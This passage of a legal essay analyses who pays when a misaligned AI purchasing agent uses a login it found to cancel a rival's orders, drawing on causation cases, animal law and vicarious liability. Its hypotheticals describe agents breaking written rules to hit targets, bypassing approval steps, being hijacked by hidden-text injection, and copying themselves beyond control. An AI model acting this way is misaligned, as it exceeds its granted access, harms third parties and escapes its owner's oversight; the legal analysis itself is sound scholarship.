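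A child is a better comparison than an adult stranger, because a child can have its own purposes while under someone's supervision. Under the common law, parents are not automatically liable for what their children do, but they are liable if they supervised them carelessly. By analogy, the owner cannot use the agent's decision as an excuse, but the rival must still prove that the owner was careless. The comparison also fits some systems badly. A model that can break into another company's computers is not childlike in ability, and its owner may be much less able to control it than a parent is to control a six-year-old.

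### Acts that the defendant should have guarded against

Even if a court accepted that the agent's decision was as free as an adult's, the distributor could still lose, because even a deliberate crime often fails to break the chain of causation. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole a diamond bracelet. The decorator had to pay for it because the reason for locking the door was to prevent theft.

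The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders from a Borstal (a youth detention institution) to an island in Poole Harbour. The officers disobeyed their instructions and went to bed. Seven of the offenders escaped, took a yacht and collided with another one, which they boarded and damaged further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from Borstals before.

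The Home Office argued that nobody is liable for a wrong committed by another adult who is not acting on their behalf. Lord Reid answered that the yacht's owners were suing over the officers' own carelessness, not asking the Home Office to take responsibility for the trainees' acts, and that the officers ought to have seen that the trainees would probably take a boat. A majority of the judges, working from assumed facts, held that the claim could go ahead. The distributor's rival could give the same answer, because it is suing over the exposed login and the missing approval step, regardless of who or what took advantage of them.

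Part of Lord Reid's speech would help the distributor. He thought it enough for an inanimate link in the chain that the kind of damage was foreseeable, but a human act had to be "very likely to happen", and a mere foreseeable possibility was not enough. An owner therefore has a reason to argue that its agent makes decisions much as a person does. If there was a 1 in 200 chance each year that the agent would sabotage a competitor, the sabotage was foreseeable but far from very likely. On Lord Reid's test, the distributor would win if the court treated the agent like an adult and could lose if the court treated it like a machine.

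Building a defence on this would be unwise. Weinrib objected in *Causation, Care and Criminals* that Lord Reid had replaced foreseeability with likelihood and had relied on only two of the many cases on intervening acts. In one of those two, a Scottish showman advertised a balloon descent in the 1880s. The balloon came down on a farm, and the crowd that rushed to see it broke the fences and ruined the crops. The showman had not wanted a crowd in that field, but the court let the claim proceed because an advertised balloon naturally draws one.

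Later judges were uneasy with Lord Reid's test too. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main and damaged Mrs Lamb's house, and squatters did nearly £30,000 of further damage while it stood empty. The trial judge applied Lord Reid's test and found the squatters' damage too remote. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result, but Lord Denning rejected the test and decided the case on policy grounds.

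American law makes it harder for the owner to avoid liability. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the common law in its Restatements, which are not binding until a court adopts them. Under § 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, if the likelihood of a certain act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, the act doesn't excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. According to Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), conduct can be negligent because it creates a risk through the foreseeable action of a third person, an animal or a force of nature. An American court could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent without deciding which of these it most resembles.

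The Restatement (Third) drops the term "superseding cause" but, as Open Casebook notes, leads to much the same results. Under § 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. Under § 34, when an independent act also causes the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) described a lower court's use of this approach in an injured rescuer's claim against a taxi company. The lower court reasoned that even a deliberate crime would not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm fell within the risks to expect from the defendant's conduct. These sections concern physical and emotional harm, so a court would have to extend them by analogy to the rival's financial loss.

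Under § 34, the distributor's liability depends on what it did wrong. Leaving a login where the agent could find it was careless because something might use it without permission, and the agent did. But suppose the distributor had secured every login and its only mistake was to set no limit on the agent's spending. Suppose the agent then broke into the rival's ordering system by a route nobody had thought of. A spending limit protects against overspending, not sabotage, so the distributor would have a good argument that its liability for that mistake doesn't cover this harm. The argument would work just as well if the agent had malfunctioned, so it doesn't depend on the agent having a goal of its own.

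### The Taskforce's conclusion

The Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted, may influence courts, although it is not law. English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

The Taskforce reasoned that a firm, like a knife manufacturer, is generally not liable when a criminal misuses its AI. But it considered a firm "highly likely" to be liable for its AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely the firm supervised it or should have.

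That conclusion omits Lord Reid's "very likely" test, so if a court follows the Taskforce, the distributor cannot escape liability merely because the agent's act was improbable. The Taskforce's definition of AI as "a technology that is autonomous" also weakens the defence. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this covers an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs and a limited ability to control the results. An owner who deploys such a technology should expect it to be unpredictable, and so would have to show that acts of this *kind* were unforeseeable.

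The Taskforce uses "highly likely" in answering a question about causation, so the phrase does not imply strict liability. A claim in negligence still needs a duty of care and a breach. Mandagere reports that such a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the system failed. The Taskforce accepts that, without a contract, fault or a strict-liability rule, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted by Freshfields). It also thinks that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, which has no legal personality.

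The owner could also contest causation on the facts, arguing that an approval step would have made no difference because an agent with this goal would have got around it. This argument has some basis, since Singapore's IMDA described an agent that did bypass an approval step. The rival would have to prove what the agent would have done, which may be impossible to reconstruct from the model's workings.

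Mandagere describes several ways English courts could help the claimant. If the defendant's own breach caused the gap in the evidence, a court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The court did so in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had never measured the noise on the ships where a seaman worked. An owner who should have kept a log and did not could face the same treatment. The Taskforce also suggests that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to relax the ordinary test, as the House of Lords did in *Fairchild* (2002) for workers who had inhaled asbestos dust at several employers. Those workers only had to show that an employer had materially increased the risk. But English judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, so the rival should not count on it for a commercial loss.

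### How generally should a court describe the harm?

As with force majeure, foreseeability depends on how broadly one describes what happened. Two British cases from 1963 show this. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one into the hole, and a freak explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. In the Court of Appeal's *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Limited*, a lid fell into a vat of very hot liquid without causing a harmful splash. A minute or two later, an unexpected chemical reaction threw the liquid out and burned a worker. He lost because, although a splash would have been foreseeable, the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

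These cases are hard to reconcile except by saying that one court described the event broadly and the other narrowly. The distributor would rely on *Doughty*, and the rival on *Hughes*.

Several scholars favour the broader description. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold AI developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if they could not have foreseen the specific harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

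Abungu focuses more on when a court asks the question. In many American states, foreseeability is part of the duty of care, which a judge decides, often before any jury hears the case. Courts in states such as New York examine the particular facts at this stage. Abungu gives the example of an AI agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly lowers the priority of a heart patient, who dies. The developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the mistake, and the judge might dismiss the claim.

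Under Abungu's proposal, the judge would ask only whether the victim suffered personal injury through the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent. If so, the harm would count as foreseeable for the purposes of duty. A jury would then decide from the detailed facts whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote. Courts that already presume a duty would keep doing so, and only something extraordinary, such as a threat to national security, would displace the presumption.

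Abungu justifies this by arguing that opacity and autonomy result from developers' choices. Developers could use more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees, but prefer complex neural networks because they perform better. Critics could reply that unpredictability is intrinsic to such systems. This reply has some merit, since a decision tree could not do the purchasing agent's job, and the only real alternative may have been not to build the agent. But the developer still chose to build it, expecting to profit. An owner who replaces ordinary stock-control software with an agent makes a similar but smaller choice.

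The proposal would not help the rival, because it covers only personal injury claims against developers. It also only partly solves the problem of description, because Abungu accepts that a claim can still fail at the later stage if the type of injury or the chain of events was unforeseeable. A defendant who loses the narrow argument before the judge can therefore repeat it to the jury.

A court can sensibly choose the level of description by looking at the precaution the owner failed to take. The distributor could have required an employee to approve each cancellation, which would have protected any company whose orders the agent might cancel, whichever login it used. The company's identity and the login don't affect whether a reasonable owner would have added the approval step, so a court has no good reason to include them when it asks what was foreseeable.

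### Whether the owner should have known

Foreseeability also depends on what the owner knew or ought to have known. By the end of July 2026, the United Nations panel had publicly warned about agents violating instructions, and the break-in at Hugging Face was on the public record. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discussed the break-in alongside the Taskforce's statement.

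Some of these documents would help the rival more than others. The panel's warning proves that the risk was public knowledge, but it doesn't give a parts distributor practical steps to take. The Hugging Face incident involved a leading AI company's own models under test, and the distributor could fairly say that it had bought purchasing software. A developer's published test in which the same product used passwords it happened to find would be much more damaging to the distributor, because it would identify both the danger and the obvious precaution.

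Courts judge a defendant by what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two patients in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. The hospital was not negligent, because the danger was not generally known until a textbook described it in 1951. Lord Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". An owner whose agent did something strange in 2023 could rely on this case much more easily than one whose agent did the same thing in late 2026.

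Being small or inexperienced does not by itself lower the standard of care. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal expected a learner driver to drive as well as a competent one. But what a competent business should know depends on the business. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), an English judge said that an employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge of workplace dangers, and must take more precautions if it knows more about them than most employers do.

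A court could well expect a small distributor to read the instructions and warnings that came with a product that can cancel orders, and to notice well-publicised failures of that product. It would probably not expect the distributor to read research papers or United Nations reports. If the developer buried the test results on page 180 of a technical document while its sales staff called the agent safe, a court could more easily excuse the distributor's ignorance, and the developer would have more trouble defending its conduct. A bank or a large retailer with its own AI team would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent's behaviour, because it understands AI better.

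### What reasonable care costs

Even an owner who knows about a risk does not have to take every possible precaution against it. American courts often use a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after an unattended barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Under this rule, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

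Suppose the purchasing agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $400,000 loss, which makes the expected loss $2,000 a year. The distributor is negligent if it leaves out an approval step that would remove the risk for $1,500 a year, but not if the only effective safeguard costs $5,000 a year. If the agent cancels the orders in the second case, the rival bears the whole $400,000, although it had no say in the decision to go without the safeguard and saved nothing by it.

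The result is sensitive to the probability:

| Yearly chance of the loss | Expected yearly loss | Negligent to omit a $1,500 safeguard? | Negligent to omit a $5,000 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | $1,000 | No | No |
| 1 in 200 | $2,000 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 50 | $8,000 | Yes | Yes |

The $5,000 safeguard becomes necessary once the yearly chance rises above 1 in 80. In the published-tests variant, the developer's results might show that the agent misbehaves often enough to exceed that threshold. The distributor would then be negligent for omitting a safeguard it could reasonably have skipped before the results came out.

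A careful lawyer would adjust the sums in other ways. If the $1,500 approval step would prevent only 70% of the expected loss, it saves $1,400 a year, and leaving it out is no longer negligent. The owner must also count expected losses to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. If the $5,000 safeguard would also prevent $3,500 a year in expected losses to other firms, it saves $5,500 in total, and the distributor should pay for it. The developer may also be able to fix the problem much more cheaply. If 1,000 customers each create an expected loss of $2,000, a $500,000 change to the model that prevents a year's losses of $2 million is clearly worthwhile, even though no single customer should buy the $5,000 safeguard.

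Not using an agent is always an available precaution. Mandagere notes that a court may ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. If the agent saves the distributor $60,000 a year compared with employing a clerk, giving it up would cost far more than the $2,000 expected loss. If it saves only $1,000, the distributor should have kept the clerk, assuming the clerk would not create a similar risk.

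Courts rarely have such precise figures, and juries decide most American cases by asking what a reasonable person would have done. English judges weigh the same factors less formally. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball on a quiet road, because balls had been hit out of the ground only about six times in 30 years. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a ship's engineer let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. The risk of fire was small, but ignoring it was negligent because stopping the leak would have cost nothing. Many precautions for AI agents, such as moving a password out of a shared folder, cost almost nothing, and an owner who fails to take one cannot rely on the low probability of harm.

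An essay in Noema argues that this standard is too lenient towards AI developers. It claims that developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury, even if their engineers knew that the existing safeguards were unlikely to hold. The $5,000 example illustrates the same complaint, since the distributor might know all about the risk and still owe nothing. But the distributor would win because it had been careful enough, and it would have won for the same reason if an ordinary software bug had caused the harm.

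### When an outsider hijacks the agent

The distributor has a much better argument if an outsider planted the instruction to cancel the orders. The attacker is a person who acted freely, knew what would happen and intended it, so the attack meets Hart and Honoré's description without any debate about the nature of AI. The rival could also, in theory, sue the attacker, who may be anonymous or abroad. Some American states let a jury assign part of the blame to an absent wrongdoer, which can reduce what the owner pays.

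The Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer also helps the distributor, but less than it helps a developer. According to Pinsent Masons, the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be before a firm was liable for its misuse. A knife manufacturer has no control over a knife after selling it, but the distributor runs its agent every day and decides what it can read and which accounts it can use.

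English law is also reluctant to make people responsible for strangers' crimes. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), youths set fire to an empty cinema and the flames damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner, who did not know of earlier attempts to start fires there, was not liable. Lord Goff said that there is generally no duty to prevent such harm, but he made an exception for a defendant who carelessly creates a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce thinks developers could be liable if they create a "source of danger". A court might apply that description to an AI agent that obeys strangers' instructions and can operate other companies' accounts.

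The distributor would therefore need to show how the attack succeeded. Suppose it had given the agent no access to any logins, installed the developer's security updates and required approval for cancellations, but the attacker got through with a technique that nobody had seen before. The distributor would probably have met its duty of care. Even if it had been careless in some unrelated way, it would have a strong argument that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause.

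In the original example, the login was in a shared folder and nobody checked the cancellations. One reason not to leave the login there was that an intruder might use it, so the attack falls within § 449 and resembles the theft of the diamond bracelet. On those facts, the distributor might be liable even if a human criminal had carried out the attack.

Some incidents will combine hijacking with a misaligned goal. Suppose the attacker used hidden text to tell the agent only to send a copy of the rival's order list, but once the agent had access, it cancelled the orders to help meet its 2% target. The attacker meant to steal information, not to stop the deliveries, so the crime explains how the agent got in but not the $400,000 loss. The distributor would again have to blame the agent's own decision for that loss.

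## What does the law do when an animal follows its own drives?

Animals are property with purposes of their own. An ox may gore a passer-by although nobody wanted it to, and the victim cannot sue the ox. Almost 4,000 years ago in Mesopotamia, the Laws of Eshnunna and the Code of Hammurabi made an owner liable for an unruly ox if he knew about its behaviour and did nothing (Klausberger, *Actio de Pauperie*, 2025). A court could apply animal law to software only by analogy, but that law shows how judges have treated owners who truthfully say that their property acted for reasons of its own.

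### The Roman action

The Twelve Tables, a Roman law code from about 450 BC, let the victim of a four-footed animal sue its owner. Lawyers call this claim the *actio de pauperie*. The owner's carelessness and the animal's state of mind were both irrelevant. The owner had to pay even though, as the jurist Ulpian explained in Scott's translation of *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), an animal cannot be guilty of a legal wrong because it lacks reason.

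Later jurists added the condition that the animal must have acted *contra naturam*, or against its nature. The owner was liable if a horse kicked somebody who was patting it, but if the horse kicked because somebody had wounded it, the victim had to sue the person who wounded it. Similarly, if a mule threw off its load because the driver had overloaded it, the victim sued over the careless loading. Some scholars think the jurists were looking for something like fault in the animal. Klausberger argues that they were looking for the source of the danger, and that the owner was liable when a tame animal's wildness emerged without an outside cause. This reading fits better with Ulpian's view that animals cannot do wrong.

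On either reading, the owner was liable only if the animal had departed from its nature. If the parts distributor had told a Roman judge that its purchasing agent had abandoned its training for an aim of its own, the distributor would have helped prove the rival's case. An agent that follows an outsider's planted instruction is more like the wounded horse. The distributor might also compare its 2% shortage target to the mule's excessive load, but it set that target itself.

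An owner who lost the case could hand over the animal instead of paying, which lawyers call noxal surrender. Klausberger thinks it originally gave victims a chance to take revenge, and that later jurists saw it as a limit on the owner's loss. Under this rule, victims could recover much less than they had lost when a nearly worthless animal had done great harm.

That weakness would be much worse with AI. If the distributor rents its agent for $500 a month, the rival would receive a cheap subscription as compensation for a $400,000 loss, and the distributor could start another copy the same afternoon. The Roman claim also ended if the animal died before the parties had formally joined the case, and an owner can delete an agent in seconds. The Romans did make a sensible exception when they applied noxal surrender to slaves. An owner who had ordered the offence, or who knew about it and could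 have stopped it, had to pay in full.

The *actio de pauperie* did not cover bears and other wild animals, because these animals are wild by nature. A separate edict made their keepers strictly liable, and the keepers could not surrender the animal instead of paying.

### Wild animals and known tendencies

The common law also separates wild animals from tame ones. According to Ireland's Law Reform Commission, a keeper is strictly liable for a wild animal, or for a tame one that the keeper knows has a vicious tendency. Lawyers call the claim *scienter*, from the Latin for "knowingly".

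Section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, similarly makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it causes. Section 23 applies the same liability to any animal whose owner "knows or has reason to know" that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, if the harm results from those tendencies. Under both sections, owners are liable even if they were careful. A California decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* describes the owner of a wild animal as "an insurer" against its acts.

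The owner of a tame animal with no known dangerous tendency is generally liable only for negligence. This is the most useful part of animal law for an AI owner. If nobody had reason to suspect the agent's misaligned goal, the rival would have to prove that the owner was careless, as it would without the animal analogy.

But an owner can know about a tendency before the animal has hurt anyone. Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) describes a 1936 case in which a woman bought a dog to watch her property and chained it up during the day. The court inferred that she knew it would probably bite. The distributor's written rule against interfering with other firms' orders could support a similar inference, because few companies would give that instruction to ordinary stock-control software. But that inference would be weak if the developer supplied the rule as standard text, and judges should be reluctant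 to punish owners for writing safety rules.

### The horses on the A380

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the common-law rules on strict liability for dangerous animals. Under section 2(1), a keeper is liable for any damage done by an animal of a "dangerous species". A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are normally either likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or likely to cause severe damage if they cause any at all.

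Section 2(2) covers all other animals. The claimant must satisfy three requirements:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
- That likelihood was due to characteristics not normally found in the species, or not normally found "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
- The keeper knew about those characteristics, or an employee in charge of the animal did.

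In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords interpreted the second requirement. One night, something frightened a horse and two ponies in a field in Devon. They got past a wooden barrier and an electric fence and travelled more than a mile to the A380, a dual carriageway. The horse collided with Hossein Mirvahedy's car, seriously injuring him. The Henleys, who kept the animals, had fenced them in adequately and had not been negligent.

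The Henleys' best argument was that their horse was normal, since any horse may bolt when terrified. The judges held them liable by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that horses normally bolt only in particular circumstances, which is what the Act describes. By contrast, according to the case summary *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, Lord Nicholls thought a keeper might not be strictly liable if a cow stumbled and fell on somebody, because cows are always heavy, not just in particular circumstances.

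Under *Mirvahedy*, a keeper gains little by arguing about whether an animal was normal, because an unusually vicious horse and an ordinary horse in a panic both satisfy the second requirement. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), which the New Law Journal discusses, the Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to a horse that reared and injured its rider. The keeper only had to know that horses sometimes rear, not that this horse had a habit of it.

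The decision is controversial, but it has lasted. Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for Animals*, notes that a 2009 government consultation and two proposed bills led to no change in the Act.

### Pets and working animals

Civil-law countries also have statutes that make animal keepers liable without fault, as *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out. Article 1243 of the French Civil Code makes an animal's owner, or the person using it, liable for the damage the animal does, even if it has strayed or escaped. The defendant can escape liability by proving an external cause, as with other things in a person's keeping, but the animal's own temper doesn't count as one.

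Section 833 of the German Civil Code (BGB) is more lenient towards businesses. Its basic rule makes an animal's keeper strictly liable if the animal kills or injures a person or damages property. German courts apply this rule when the harm results from the unpredictable, self-willed behaviour typical of animals, so the animal's independence is the reason the keeper is liable.

However, in 1908 the German legislature added an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's trade or livelihood. A farmer whose cow breaks out can avoid liability by proving that he took reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened even if he had. If the purchasing agent is treated as a working animal, the distributor could try to prove that it had been careful, but it would have to explain the login in the shared folder. Even this exception depends on the keeper's precautions, not on whether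 the animal had its own reasons for acting.

### Events that do not excuse the keeper

Under section 510 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the possessor of a wild animal or an abnormally dangerous domestic one remains strictly liable even if the harm would not have happened without an unexpected event. That event may be a force of nature, the act of another animal, or the innocent, negligent or reckless conduct of a third person.

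In the 1957 English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus*, a small dog belonging to the manager of a sideshow ran at the circus's elephants and barked. One of the elephants chased it, knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The court held the circus liable even though somebody else's dog had provoked the elephant.

By the same reasoning, a strictly liable AI owner could not escape liability by proving that the developer trained the model carelessly. A deliberate attack might be a defense, because § 510 does not mention intentional misconduct. The Restatement's parallel rule on abnormally dangerous activities expressly leaves that question open, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016).

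Most of the defences that remain concern the victim's behaviour. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, a keeper isn't liable for damage that is wholly the victim's fault, and isn't liable under section 2 if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. Trespassers often cannot recover damages, and a court can reduce the damages of a victim who was partly at fault. American law has similar defences, including provocation, and Dog Bite Law's *Restatement of Torts* adds an exception for people such as public officers who keep an animal because their duties require it. None of these helps the distributor on the original facts. If the rival's staff had carelessly put the login in a folder that other firms could open, the distributor could ask for the damages to be reduced.

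### Is a general-purpose agent wild or tame?

The American definition of a wild animal does not fit the purchasing agent, because it covers only categories of animal that are likely to cause personal injury. The English definition is closer because it refers only to severe damage, which an AI agent could cause if it can use other companies' accounts. Most animal rules also concern physical harm, so the rival would have difficulty recovering a purely financial loss even if a court accepted the analogy.

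There is a reasonable case for classing agents as wild animals. According to *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003), one might expect strict liability when keepers can control a risk much better than potential victims can, such as when the animals are exotic and the public knows little about them. Similarly, the rival did not know how the distributor's agent behaved, or perhaps even that it existed.

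If the law treated AI agents as wild animals, safety training would not protect their owners from liability. The judge in the circus case accepted that the elephant was highly trained and no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus was strictly liable because the law classed all elephants as dangerous. An agent's owner could likewise be liable even after proving that the agent had behaved perfectly for three years.

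"Tame" nevertheless describes most office agents better. Businesses keep them for routine work, as they once kept horses, and usually rely on them to behave. The label also matters less in England after *Mirvahedy*. Purchasing agents do not normally sabotage competitors, but one might if it had a numerical target, a shortage of stock and access to a login. Those are "particular circumstances", and a $400,000 loss is severe. The distributor's liability would then depend mainly on what it knew.

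### Does one copy's behaviour give notice about the others?

Suppose that in March a furniture retailer's agent used a password it had found to cancel a competitor's orders, and in May the distributor's agent, a copy of the same model, did the same. If the agents were dogs, a bite by the first in March would be very little evidence of how the second would behave in May, even if both came from the same litter.

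American courts have been cautious about judging how dangerous an animal is by the group it belongs to. A comment to § 23 suggests that courts might one day consider whether a particular sex within a species is unusually dangerous. A man injured by a ram relied on this comment in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), but the Washington Court of Appeals declined to change the rule for male livestock. English law is more flexible, because the Act's definition of "species" includes sub-species and varieties. According to Oxford University Press, dog breeds seem to count as sub-species.

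Copies of a model are much more alike than rams or bulldogs, because they contain the same trained parameters. If the tendency came from training, the March incident is good evidence about every copy of that version. But an agent's aims also depend on its instructions, permissions and memories. If the retailer had told its agent to use any password it could find, the incident would be weak evidence about the distributor's agent. A court should therefore ask whether the two agents ran the same version of the model and shared the circumstances that produced the behaviour.

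A court must also ask whether the distributor knew of the danger. A report from the retailer would put the developer on notice about all its customers' agents, but it would not automatically inform those customers. In English law, the knowledge of a stock clerk in charge of the agent would count as the distributor's knowledge. In American law, "reason to know" means having information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger, and it does not include a duty to look for that information. A distributor that ignored the developer's warning email would have reason to know, as would one that had read the developer's published tests. One that received no warning might avoid strict liability, although a court could still find it negligent for not keeping itself informed.

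### A proposal to adapt the Animals Act

Joshua Krook, in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests a new law based on the Animals Act. He compares releasing an AI agent "into the wild" to letting a wild animal loose. The user, as the agent's keeper, would be strictly liable if the agent belonged to a "dangerous species". His examples of such species include agents with known criminal features, agents without safeguards, and openly available models that nobody has tested to a proper standard.

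Under the Act, the last keeper of an escaped animal remains responsible for it until somebody else becomes its keeper. In Roman law, by contrast, an owner lost ownership of a bear when it escaped. A rule like the Act's would be useful for AI because it would stop an owner from avoiding liability by arguing that its agent had copied itself to a server nobody controlled.

Krook raises an objection to his own proposal. If misalignment is random and sporadic, a user may be unable to know that an agent is dangerous, and so would not be liable. But this objection applies only under section 2(2) of the Act, where liability depends on what the keeper knows. Under section 2(1), the keeper of a dangerous species is liable whether or not he knows about the danger. A legislature could therefore avoid the objection by classing certain agents as dangerous. It would need to choose those agents cautiously,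 because even careful users would then have to pay for harm they had no reason to expect.

The objection is a good one if the law requires knowledge, but it applies to users more than to developers. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of sabotaging a competitor in any year. A distributor with one agent would wait 200 years, on average, to see this happen. A developer with 1,000 such customers would expect about five incidents a year, and if the incidents were independent, the chance of a year without any would be less than 1%. The developer would soon learn about the problem if its customers noticed and reported it. A known-tendency rule for AI would therefore work badly unless developers had to pass such reports on to users.

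A tendency can also be known even if it rarely shows. Horses seldom bolt through electric fences, and the Henleys could not have predicted which night theirs would, but they were liable because people know that frightened horses bolt. Once enough people know that agents sometimes break rules to meet targets, a court that followed *Welsh v Stokes* could treat that general knowledge as sufficient.

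### Where the comparison fails

Animal law focuses mostly on keepers because there is no manufacturer to sue. Breeders influence temperament, but nobody designs a horse the way a developer trains a model. An AI owner can point to a company that shaped the system's behaviour, tested it and sold it. That makes it less fair to treat the owner as the only person responsible, but it doesn't make the behaviour external to the owner's business.

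A farmer who has kept the same bull for six years knows its habits, but a developer can replace the model behind the distributor's agent overnight. The new version may have lost an old tendency or acquired a new one, so the distributor's experience with the earlier version could be a poor guide. A court would need to know which version was running when the orders were cancelled.

The biggest difference between an animal and an AI agent is that owners give agents credentials. A dog can bite only the people it can reach, but an owner can extend an agent's reach by changing a setting. An agent with no access to other companies' accounts is fairly harmless to them whatever its goals are. It becomes dangerous when its owner lets it open a folder that contains a rival's login. In animal cases, courts consider what kind of animal the defendant kept and what the defendant knew about it. For an AI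 agent, they would also have to consider what the owner had allowed it to do.

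## Is a misaligned AI like an employee who acts for his own ends?

Employees often hold passwords and keys that they can use to harm others for their own purposes. When they do, courts sometimes excuse the employer because the employee was acting for himself. This is the most promising precedent for an owner who wants to blame an AI's misaligned goal.

Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the work. It is strict, so the employer pays even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. According to Clyde & Co's *Vicarious liability* (2025), the wrongdoer must be an employee or somebody in a relationship "akin" to employment, which excludes a true independent contractor. The wrong must also be closely connected with the work, and the employee's motives matter to this second condition.

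### Frolics and disobedience

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked a man down. Baron Parke said the master was liable if the servant had gone out of his way while on his master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". Lawyers still call a complete departure from the job a frolic, and a minor departure a detour.

An employee's disobedience doesn't by itself free the employer from liability. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to block a competitor's, although the company had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was trying to help its business. Lord Nicholls took the same view in *Dubai Aluminium v Salaam* (2002). He called it "a fact of life" that agents sometimes defy express instructions, and thought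 it fair for the business to bear the risk.

If the parts distributor's purchasing agent were a human buyer, *Limpus* would leave the distributor with almost no defense. The buyer would have sabotaged a competitor, against a written rule, to meet the distributor's own 2% shortage target.

### The auditor with a grudge

The best precedent for the owner is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). In July 2013 the supermarket chain Morrisons gave Andrew Skelton, a senior internal auditor, a verbal warning for minor misconduct, and he developed an irrational grudge against the company. That November its external auditors, KPMG, asked for payroll data. Skelton's manager told him to collect and send it, as he had done the year before, so he received the names, addresses, bank details and salaries of about 126,000 employees.

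Skelton sent the data to KPMG as instructed, but he also copied it onto a USB stick. In January 2014 he posted the details of 98,998 employees on a public file-sharing site from home. He used an untraceable phone, software that disguises a computer's identity, and a false email account designed to frame a colleague. In March, on the day Morrisons was due to announce its financial results, he sent the data anonymously to three newspapers, one of which alerted the company. Skelton went to prison for eight years. Morrisons spent more than £2.26 million dealing with the immediate aftermath, and 9,263 current and former employees sued it.

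The trial judge held that Morrisons was not liable to the employees for any breach of its own duties, but was vicariously liable for what Skelton did, because it had trusted him with the data and the leak followed in an unbroken chain of events. The Court of Appeal agreed. Both courts relied on *Mohamud* (2016), an earlier case that Morrisons had lost, in which an attendant at one of its petrol stations ordered a customer to leave, followed him to his car and assaulted him. Lord Toulson said in that case that the attendant's motive was "irrelevant".

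The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Lord Reed explained that the lower courts had taken the remark out of context. The attendant had been purporting to act for his employer when he told the customer to stay away, so it didn't matter why he had become so angry. Skelton's task was to send the data to KPMG, not to publish it. His job gave him the opportunity to publish it, but neither opportunity nor an unbroken chain of causation is enough to make an employer vicariously liable. Whether he was acting on his employer's business or for personal reasons was "highly material", and he had been pursuing a vendetta against Morrisons.

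### When a private motive does not excuse the employer

In *Lister and Others v Hesley Hall Ltd* (2001), the House of Lords held a company that ran a school vicariously liable for the acts of an employee who was clearly not serving its interests. He was the warden of a school boarding house, and he sexually abused boys in his care. The company had undertaken to look after the boys and had entrusted that job to him, and Lord Steyn found the abuse "inextricably interwoven" with his duties.

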